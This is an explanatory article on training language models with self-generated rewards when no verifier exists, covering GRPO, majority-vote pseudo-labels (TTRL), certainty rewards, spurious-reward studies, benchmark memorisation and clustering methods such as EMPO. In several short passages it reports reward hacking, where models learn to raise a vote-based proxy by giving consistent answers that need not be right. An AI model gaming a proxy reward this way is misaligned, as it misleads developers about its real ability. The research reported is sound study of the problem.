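# Training language models on several sampled answers when no automatic verifier exists

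## Training without a reward that can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling outputs from it, scoring them, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers rely on it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a short program can score an output by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. No such program exists for much of what people ask language models to do. Researchers have therefore looked for rewards they can compute from the model's own outputs, and many of the resulting methods begin by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing them.

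A *prompt* is the text a model receives, such as a maths problem, and a *completion* is one full output for that prompt. The model produces a completion one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, so two completions of the same prompt usually differ. The *policy* is the model seen as a probability distribution over completions, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with completion $y$. A *verifier* is an automatic procedure that decides whether a completion is correct. The *gold reward* $r(x,y)$ is the score the true objective would assign, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one.

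### From rewards to updates

Training aims to maximise the expected reward over prompts and completions, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is just the model's average accuracy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

To increase $J$, the training software needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, give it in the standard form:

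$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,], \qquad A(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[\,r(x,y')\,].$$

The formula follows from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average we can estimate from samples. This doesn't require differentiating the reward, so the verifier can be any program. The *advantage* $A$ is a completion's reward minus the average reward for its prompt. Subtracting the average makes the estimate much less noisy without changing the expected gradient, because $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own completions.

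That average is unknown and has to be estimated. The older algorithm PPO does this by training a second network, often about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources. It samples a group of completions for each prompt and uses the group's mean reward as the estimate.

If five of eight completions receive a reward of 1 and three receive 0, the mean reward is 0.625. Each rewarded completion has an advantage of +0.375, and each of the others has −0.625. The update raises the probability of the five and lowers that of the three. It pushes harder on each failure because failures are rarer in this group, and the positive and negative advantages balance (5 × 0.375 = 3 × 0.625). Because the advantage is purely relative, developers often run GRPO with far more completions per prompt than older methods use,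 according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, about 0.484 in the example, which gives +0.77 and −1.29. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected that this gives extra weight to questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, where the standard deviation is small, and their variant omits the division. The division roughly triples the advantages when seven of eight answers are correct, compared with roughly doubling them when five are.

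If all eight completions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 16 completions for each of 256 maths prompts from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and only 164 of the groups contained both right and wrong answers. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, removes groups in which every completion earns the same reward (*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, 2026).

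The update uses only the numerical value of each reward. In the example, the arithmetic would be the same whether the five completions matched an answer key or only matched one another. A developer without a verifier can therefore substitute another number for the reward, and the algorithm will still run. Whether the model improves depends on how that number relates to correctness.

Many training recipes add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy away from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. For each prompt the objective becomes

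$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as the policy shifts probability onto completions that the reference policy rarely produced. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. For a fixed reward the best policy has a closed form, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, use in their analysis:

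$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With a reward of 0 or 1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a rewarded completion against an unrewarded one by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the rewarded completions start with 62.5% of the probability, they end with about 82% when $\beta = 1$ and with more than 99.99% when $\beta = 0.1$. So the penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it has no bearing on whether the rewarded completions were the right ones.

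Liu and colleagues trace the penalty to training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a learned model that is accurate only on outputs close to those it was trained on. A rule-based verifier stays accurate as the policy changes, so they dropped the penalty and saved the memory and computation that the reference model needs. A substitute reward can lose accuracy as the policy changes, which may be a reason to restore the penalty. Shafayat and colleagues trained on majority votes with a penalty coefficient of 0.001, and Wilson and colleagues with no penalty.

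### Why a verifier may be missing

Some problems have a single right answer that nobody has. A newly written competition problem may have an integer answer, which a program could easily compare with a key, but no key exists. The developer can instead compare the completions with one another, treat the answer that most of them reach as correct (a *pseudo-label*), and reward the completions that match it. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on benchmark questions without using the answers. A problem with an unknown answer may still have a verifier. Indefinite integrals, an example from He and colleagues, are hard to find, but a program can check a proposed solution numerically at a handful of points.

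No simple program can grade a written proof by comparing it with a correct textbook proof, because a model's proof might take a different route and be correct, or follow the textbook almost word for word and contain a fatal gap. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can check the ground-truth answer, and long proofs are their main case. They use the likelihood of the reference proof as a substitute reward. The model writes out some reasoning, and the software measures how probable the reference proof is given that reasoning. Another version averages this probability over several samples of reasoning. They acknowledge that the boundary between verifiable and unverifiable data is often blurry. For instance, if the theorem and its proof are restated in the formal language Lean, a proof checker can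 check the proof in seconds.

Other requests have no single right answer, such as a request for advice on breaking bad news to a friend or for the opening paragraph of a short story. Two good completions may not share a sentence, so there is no final answer to vote on and no single reference whose likelihood would be a fair test of the other completions. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading rubrics for language models, no program can verify correctness for the vast majority of real-world tasks. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not show that voting methods work on open-ended tasks, where a response can meet some requirements and miss others. A substitute reward for such prompts has to score completions by degree. It can score a completion by its closeness in meaning to a reference synthesised from several completions,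 or by how well it helps to predict what the other completions contain. Rubrics and judge models are another option.

Each of these substitutes defines a *surrogate objective*, a quantity that a developer can compute without the gold reward and optimise in its place. When a surrogate is built from the model's own completions, the reward for one completion depends on the others in its group, and so on the current policy. The same completion of the same problem can therefore earn 1 early in training and 0 later, whereas its gold reward never changes. Shafayat and colleagues call such a reward a proxy for correctness and warn of *reward hacking*, in which the model learns to raise the proxy by giving consistent answers that need not be right.

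### Agreement between completions and certainty within one

Where there is no reference answer to lean on, researchers have mostly used one of two signals, and it is easy to run them together because both sound like confidence. Agreement is a relation between completions. Its basic measure is the *vote share*, the fraction of completions for a prompt that give a particular answer. Certainty is a property of a single completion, namely how concentrated the model's probabilities were while producing it. A simple *certainty reward* is the average log-probability of the completion's tokens:

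$$r_{\text{cert}} = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in $y$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average because the log-probability of a whole completion is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Other versions use the entropy of the next-token distribution, or its distance from a uniform one. He and colleagues sort existing methods in much the same way as *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework. *DE-Venus* distinguishes between methods that infer a target from repeated responses and methods that turn confidence directly into a reward.

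The two signals, agreement and certainty, can differ. Five completions may all reach the answer 12 by different routes, each full of improbable tokens, so agreement is high but certainty is low. Two others may consist of highly probable tokens throughout and still give different answers, 12 and 15.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of choosing a final answer from 40 completions per question, sampled from Google's PaLM-540B. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, choosing the most common answer was right 74.4% of the time. Weighting each vote by the completion's length-normalised probability, a measure of the model's certainty, gave 74.1%, no better than the plain count. Scoring each answer by the average probability of its completions, regardless of how many there were, gave 22.1% with length-normalised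 probabilities and 56.3% with raw ones. A single greedy completion, which takes the most probable token at every step, gave 56.5%. The normalised probabilities were all close together, and Wang and colleagues concluded that the model could not distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones very well. These results suggest that certainty is a poor substitute for agreement, but they come from one 2022 model and from choosing among answers rather than training on them, so they don't show that certainty rewards fail.

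Measuring agreement requires a group of completions and a program that can extract and compare their answers, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have no criterion for voting. Measuring certainty requires only one completion, which can be any kind of text. Both signals come from the model itself, however, and its completions are not independent. *DE-Venus* warns that samples from one policy can share an error, which the vote then reinforces.

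### Origins of the idea

Both signals have roots in classification, the task of assigning inputs to categories. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They maximised $L(\theta) - \lambda H(\theta)$, where $L$ is the log-likelihood of the known labels and $H$ is the average entropy of the classifier's predictions on the unlabelled examples, so that confident predictions scored better. The method assumes that the classes are well separated. Across 75 artificial set-ups, its error rate was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier without the unlabelled data and 10.4% with every label known. When the true boundary ran through the middle of each cluster of examples, making the unlabelled data uninformative, cross-validation set $\lambda$ close to zero and performance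 was about the same as with labelled data alone. A language model trained without labels lacks this safeguard unless the developer keeps a small labelled set aside.

*Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013) trained on the class with the highest predicted probability as if it were the true label. Lee described this as effectively equivalent to penalising entropy.

Wang and colleagues introduced *self-consistency decoding*, which samples many chains of reasoning, discards the reasoning, and returns the most frequent final answer. They hypothesized that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on an answer more often than incorrect ones do. The method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. They restricted it to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but noted that it could be extended to free text with a good measure of consistency between texts.

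Later in 2022, Huang, Gu and colleagues turned the votes into training data in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They sampled 32 chains of reasoning per question from a 540-billion-parameter model, kept every chain that reached the majority answer, whether or not that answer was correct, and fine-tuned the model on those chains. The accuracy of the model's majority answer on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%. The method could tolerate wrong majority answers because vote share tracked accuracy closely. Wrong majority answers tended to have fewer chains behind them, so they added less to the training set.

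Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) also used the losing answers in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. They sampled eight completions per question, paired one that gave the answer with the most votes with one that gave the answer with the fewest, and trained the model to prefer the first. They weighted each pair by its margin, so five votes against one gave a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5, and skipped questions where the leading answer had less than half the votes. Two rounds of training raised Meta's Llama-3 8B from 41.17% to 63.91% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. A similar method that built its pairs from gold answers reached 64.29%. The gain on the harder MATH benchmark was only 5.26 points. Training also made the completions agree so often that losing answers became hard to find, so they had to draw eight more completions with more random sampling.

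These methods ran for one or a few rounds and kept the votes fixed within each round. In 2025, Zuo and colleagues, and Shafayat and colleagues, moved the vote into an online reinforcement-learning loop. The software samples new completions and takes a new vote at every step, so the pseudo-labels change as the model does.

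## Rewarding agreement with the majority answer

Zuo and colleagues call their version of this loop *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL) because the model trains on the same questions it is later tested on.

### One training step

The software takes a question and samples 64 completions from the current policy. It extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each one, takes the most frequent answer as the pseudo-label $\hat a$, and gives a reward of 1 to every completion that matches it:

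$$\hat a = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{64} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a].$$

All 64 answers count towards the vote, but GRPO updates the policy using only 32 of the completions, which saves computation. The next pass through the questions starts with 64 new completions and a new vote.

Suppose 20 of the 64 completions answer 204, 14 answer 113, and the other 30 are spread over many different numbers, so the pseudo-label is 204. If 10 of the 32 completions in the update answer 204, the mean reward is 0.3125, so those 10 have an advantage of +0.69 and the other 22 have −0.31, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If 204 is correct, an answer key would have given the same rewards. If 113 is correct, the update makes the correct completions less likely and the ones that answered 204 more likely, though the scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0.

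Zuo and colleagues' published pseudo-code has no separate rule for ties or for completions without a readable answer. It counts answers with a standard Python tool that breaks ties in favour of the answer sampled first. It also keeps completions that lack an answer. If the extraction program returned the same blank value for all of them, the blanks would count as votes for a single answer. They could then win on a hard question where many completions hit the length limit, and training would reward the model for not answering. *SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which also trains on majority votes, breaks ties by choosing the shortest of the tied answers. It also drops any question whose leading answer has a vote share outside a set range, which removes questions with near-unanimous or very scattered answers.

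Small benchmarks need many passes. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong school students. With 64 completions per problem on each pass, they sampled 153,600 completions in total, or 5,120 per problem. Replacing GRPO with PPO or with PRIME, an algorithm that also scores intermediate steps, made little difference on another benchmark. Batch size and sampling temperature (which controls how random the completions are) mattered more. Runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable value for either one failed, and the model's output stayed highly random throughout.

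### Benchmark results

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested each model separately on four benchmarks: AIME 2024, AMC (83 competition problems easier than AIME's), MATH-500 (500 problems of mixed difficulty) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options each). The table shows pass@1 in per cent before and after training, averaged over 16 completions per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
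|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (short answers) | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

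The best-known result is Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, or about eight more of the 30 questions. The same model lost 1.4 points on GPQA-Diamond. It had started there at 29.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the majority answers provided little useful signal. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 36.7 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at about the same level, gained 15.1.

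The result also depends on how Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 both before and after training, although its average over sampled completions doubled. They took the greedy score before training from Liu and colleagues. For this model, training may mostly have made sampled completions about as accurate as the greedy one.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. The method's gains fell from 45.4 points at the easiest level to 43.2, 40.0, 26.2 and 16.8 at the hardest. They concluded that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from harder questions.

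Some of the improvement on easy questions probably came from the model learning to stop. Before training, it got 25.9% of the easiest questions right but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty (level-3) questions. Its completions for the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072, and training cut this to 624. The untrained model probably scored lower on the easiest questions because it was failing to finish or to present its answer properly.

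Zuo and colleagues also found that after TTRL, the average accuracy of a single completion from Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded the starting model's maj@64 on every benchmark they checked. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, single-completion accuracy ended more than 20 points above the starting maj@16. On MATH-500, TTRL came close to reinforcement learning with the true answers to the test questions. If the pseudo-labels were fixed at the starting model's majority answers, a model that learned to reproduce all of them would only match the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, which is the ceiling for earlier methods that train on a fixed set of votes. Zuo and colleagues credit TTRL's repeated voting for the gains, since an improved model produces better labels.

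### Training on the test questions

Researchers normally train a model on one set of questions and test it on another, so that the score estimates how the model will do on new questions. TTRL trains and tests the model on the same set. The training doesn't use the correct answers, but the score measures how well the model does on those questions after practising on them. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their comparison with models trained on separate labelled data look unfair. Because the model has to practise on the questions first, the method is practical for someone with a large batch of hard questions and time to spare, but not for someone who wants a quick answer to one question.

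When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its accuracy also rose on the others. The model had therefore learned something beyond the answers to particular questions, though this could be a habit such as finishing within the length limit, which would also carry over. In March 2026 Zuo and colleagues wrote on the project's code page that unsupervised reinforcement learning is particularly well suited to test-time training.

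Majority votes can also supply rewards on a separate training set. Fang and colleagues had the model write new problems based on 500 from the MATH training set, then trained it on its own majority answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 47.6% to 48.6% on MATH-500 after one round of training and to 52.6% after three. One round with true answers to 7,500 MATH training problems gave 49.7%. The one-round figures are the fairer comparison, and they show that majority answers did slightly worse than true answers. Zuo and colleagues reported a much larger gain for the same model, from 43.9% to 61.6%, using TTRL on the MATH-500 questions themselves, though their training and evaluation settings were different.

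Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Learning on the Job*, use the test questions only to choose training tasks. They assembled a corpus of about 265,000 tasks that have verifiers. An algorithm picks 1,000 tasks that are relevant to the test questions but not too similar to one another. The model then trains on this *test-time curriculum* with true rewards. For comparison, they trained the same models on 1,000 random tasks from the corpus, and on majority votes over the test questions.

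| Model and benchmark | Before | Random tasks | Majority vote | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 22.5 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 14.2 | 20.8 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GPQA-Diamond | 29.7 | 42.8 | 29.7 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 21.7 | 41.7 | 42.5 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 38.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 56.5 | 51.1 | 58.4 |
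| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2024 | 52.5 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, AIME 2025 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 55.8 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, GPQA-Diamond | 61.9 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

Voting did best with the strongest model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, where it beat the curriculum by 5.8 points on AIME 2024 and by 10 points on AIME 2025. Hübotter and colleagues suggest that this model had become too capable for their fixed corpus. With the weakest model, Qwen3-8B-Base, voting did slightly worse than random tasks with true rewards on both AIME sets and gained nothing on GPQA-Diamond. On MATH-500, the three kinds of training ended within four points of one another for each model.

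Training on a curriculum requires a large collection of related tasks with verifiers, while voting requires only the test questions. However, a program must be able to match the answers, so Hübotter and colleagues could not use voting on their coding benchmarks. Combining the two methods, by training Qwen3-8B first on a curriculum and then on majority votes, gave the best results on all the maths benchmarks.

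These scores somewhat overstate how well every method works. Hübotter and colleagues measured accuracy on the test questions during training and report the highest point of the smoothed curve. A developer without the answers would not know when to stop training, and would do worse with any method whose accuracy later falls.

They also tried to separate better reasoning from better formatting. If badly formatted completions are no more likely to contain correct reasoning than well-formatted ones, the improvement in reasoning is at least

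$$\text{accuracy after training} - \frac{\text{accuracy before training}}{\text{share of well-formed completions before training}}.$$

For Qwen3-8B trained on a curriculum for MATH-500, this gives a lower bound of 6.0 of the 15.6 points gained. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2024, the lower bound is −26.3, which is too low to be informative. The gains Zuo and colleagues report on easy MATH-500 questions need the same kind of correction.

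### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Most of the largest TTRL gains come from Qwen2.5 models on well-known maths benchmarks. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that these models can improve almost as much on those benchmarks when the reward is unrelated to correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a separate set of maths problems with five different rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500 after 300 steps. Its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

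| Reward | Completions that receive a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | The same, using only questions where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Each one with a probability of 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | Any with something inside the answer box | 13.8 |

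The wrong-answer reward uses majority voting but keeps only the incorrect labels, and it still produced most of the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so they reward mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that any label rewards the model for giving a readable answer. Their majority-vote reward differs from TTRL because they fixed the labels before training and used separate questions. Even so, a large gain for this model on this benchmark is weak evidence that it learned any mathematics from the votes.

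These rewards seem to change which of its existing habits the model uses. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it couldn't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28.0% on the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. Without any training, making the model begin with a sentence proposing to use Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same change lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The team's follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4%. A low starting score for this model may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

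Random rewards can favour one habit over another even though the average advantage is zero and the updates should therefore cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute this to *clipping*, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of completions can change a token's probability. Once the probability has changed by more than a set fraction of its old value, often 20%, clipping blocks updates that would move it further but allows those that would bring it back.

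Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits increases. If the probability falls below the lower limit of 0.68, clipping blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so the net effect is upwards. A token at 0.5 can reach both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does with high probability.

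When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, and individual runs improved or got worse by chance. They left the exact mechanism open in their 2025 version, but offer clipping bias as the explanation in the abstract of their February 2026 revision. Majority-vote training with GRPO uses the same clipping, so part of its gain could arise in the same way.

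### Memorised benchmarks

Wu and colleagues argue that the random rewards mainly bring out Qwen models' memory of the benchmarks. They gave each model only the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

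AIME 2024, the source of TTRL's best-known result, also shows signs of contamination. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six of the 30 problems exactly, and given the first 80%, it completed 17. Llama-3.1-8B completed none from the first 60% and four from the first 80%. On AIME 2025, the Qwen model completed none from the first 60%.

For a clean test, Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions with five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them at a time. The answers were often long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so the true reward gave partial credit for close answers. With that reward, accuracy rose steadily and passed the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems got longer. Rewarding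 every answer except the right one quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did not benefit from random or wrong rewards.

This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but it doesn't show why they work on MATH-500. In Wu and colleagues' own account of clipping, the effect depends on how probable the right tokens already are. Memorization can make a token probable, but a model can also be confident about an easy problem it has never seen. On the clean problems, they also tested only the version of majority voting that keeps the wrong labels, not ordinary majority voting.

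Shao and colleagues also tested on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data. Rewarding true answers had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random and wrong-answer rewards had each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. The smaller gains from random and wrong-answer rewards on AIME 2025 would be expected if the models had seen the older questions in training.

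Later papers disagree about how much memory explains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect of random rewards under clipping mainly to changes in the randomness of the model's output. Its authors believe that their own training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math, because the datasets don't appear among the model's listed sources. The model may still have seen the test benchmarks. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation and identifies layers of the network where training appears to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, its tests count a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, and the model could have learned to solve some of those questions.

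### Results on other model families

Llama and OLMo models are a better test of majority voting, because random and wrong rewards do little for them. Shao and colleagues reran TTRL on ten models. The Qwen2.5 models improved strongly, but with few exceptions the others did not. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, however, every non-Qwen model gained on both MATH-500 and AMC. The MATH-500 gains ranged from 1.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which started at 89.6%, to 17.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

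Differences in evaluation may explain some of this. Zuo and colleagues report a starting score of 48.6% on MATH-500 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while Shao and colleagues report 36.8%. If the prompt and answer extraction method can shift the starting score by nearly 12 points, they may also affect how much room the model has to improve.

The AIME 2024 results are less useful for most of these models. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to 0, a change of about four completions out of 480. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B is an exception, rising from 51.7% to 69.2%. DeepSeek had already trained this Llama model to write long chains of reasoning, so it began with far more correct answers to vote on.

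The 15.1-point gain that Zuo and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 is probably the best evidence that the votes themselves help. When Wu and colleagues trained the same model with random rewards and with wrong majority answers, its accuracy on that benchmark either barely changed or fell. The base version of the model also shows little sign of having memorised the problems. However, the two groups used different settings, and learning to format answers could still account for part of the gain. Fang and colleagues also found a gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but it was smaller, at 5.0 points over three rounds.

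Shao and colleagues also found that rewarding true answers or majority votes made OLMo2-7B-SFT use code less, while the other three rewards, including the one for wrong answers, did not. The model had been writing code in 98% of its answers to MATH-500, and was right 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without.

Results from the newer Qwen3 models don't show whether memorisation explains the gains. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained 15 points on AIME 2025 from training on majority votes, but it came out months after that exam, so its training data may include the questions. Wu and colleagues also found signs of memorised benchmarks in the Qwen3 series.

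## What agreement rewards optimise

Benchmark scores leave open how much of the improvement comes from the votes. The mathematics of the reward shows what training on votes aims at. For a single prompt, let $p_a$ be the probability that a completion ends in answer $a$, summed over every line of reasoning that reaches it:

$$p_a = \sum_{y:\,\mathrm{ans}(y)=a} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Apart from the luck of sampling, a reward that only counts votes depends on nothing else.

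### Graded votes

The majority reward gives nothing to a completion whose answer came second, even if it lost by a single vote. The *vote-share reward* instead gives each completion the fraction of its group that agrees with it:

$$r_i = \frac{n(a_i)}{G},$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of completions with answer $a$ in a group of $G$. If five of ten completions answer A, three answer B and two answer C, the rewards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The mean reward is 0.38, so the advantages are +0.12, −0.08 and −0.18. Under the majority reward they would be +0.5 for A and −0.5 for both B and C.

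*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the vote share to answers that differ in wording. Its method, EMPO, sorts the completions into *meaning clusters* and rewards each one with the fraction of the group in its cluster. Two completions belong to the same cluster if each implies the other. Text-matching rules decide this for maths, while for other subjects a model with 1.5 billion parameters checks whether the two completions are equivalent by comparing only their final answers. The software compares each new completion with one member of every existing cluster and starts a new cluster if none matches.

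Training depends heavily on how well the answers are clustered. When Zhang and colleagues used a weaker 300-million-parameter model to compare answers, training led to frequent reward hacking. Using the better model makes training slightly longer. With it, training a 7-billion-parameter model on general questions took 14.6 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 12.4 hours for GRPO with true answers.

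In the maths experiments, models were trained on 20,000 problems without the answers and tested on five separate benchmarks with greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with true answers. Random rewards also improve this model, so the Llama results are more informative. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 20.8% to 26.3%, compared with 27.0% with true answers. Llama 3 base models gave such inconsistent answers that training failed to converge.

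For other subjects, they trained on 18,000 questions and tested on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many fields. The training questions were free-form, but a filter had removed proofs and questions with long reference answers, so most had a short answer that a judge could compare. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with five solved examples in the prompt | Cluster share | True answers |
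|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.8 | 35.3 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 46.8 | 50.1 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.7 | 51.4 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

Five solved examples improved the smallest model slightly more than training did, so its rise from 6.8% probably came from learning how to present an answer. For the largest model, training on cluster shares gave a result 7.4 points higher than the examples did and within a point of training on true answers.

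### Weighting votes by certainty

Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, combine the vote share with a measure of certainty. Let $u(a)$ be the average entropy of the next-token distribution over the completions that answer $a$, so a low value means that the model was certain while writing them. Their method, DARE, divides each answer's votes by this entropy and rescales the results to sum to one:

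$$\hat p(a) = \frac{n(a)/(u(a)+\epsilon)}{\sum_{a'} n(a')/(u(a')+\epsilon)},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It then adds a bonus for answers that are rare but certain:

$$r_i = \hat p(a_i) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{n(a_i)}{G}\right)\bigl(1 - u(a_i)\bigr).$$

It also drops answers whose $\hat p$ falls below a threshold and recomputes the rest.

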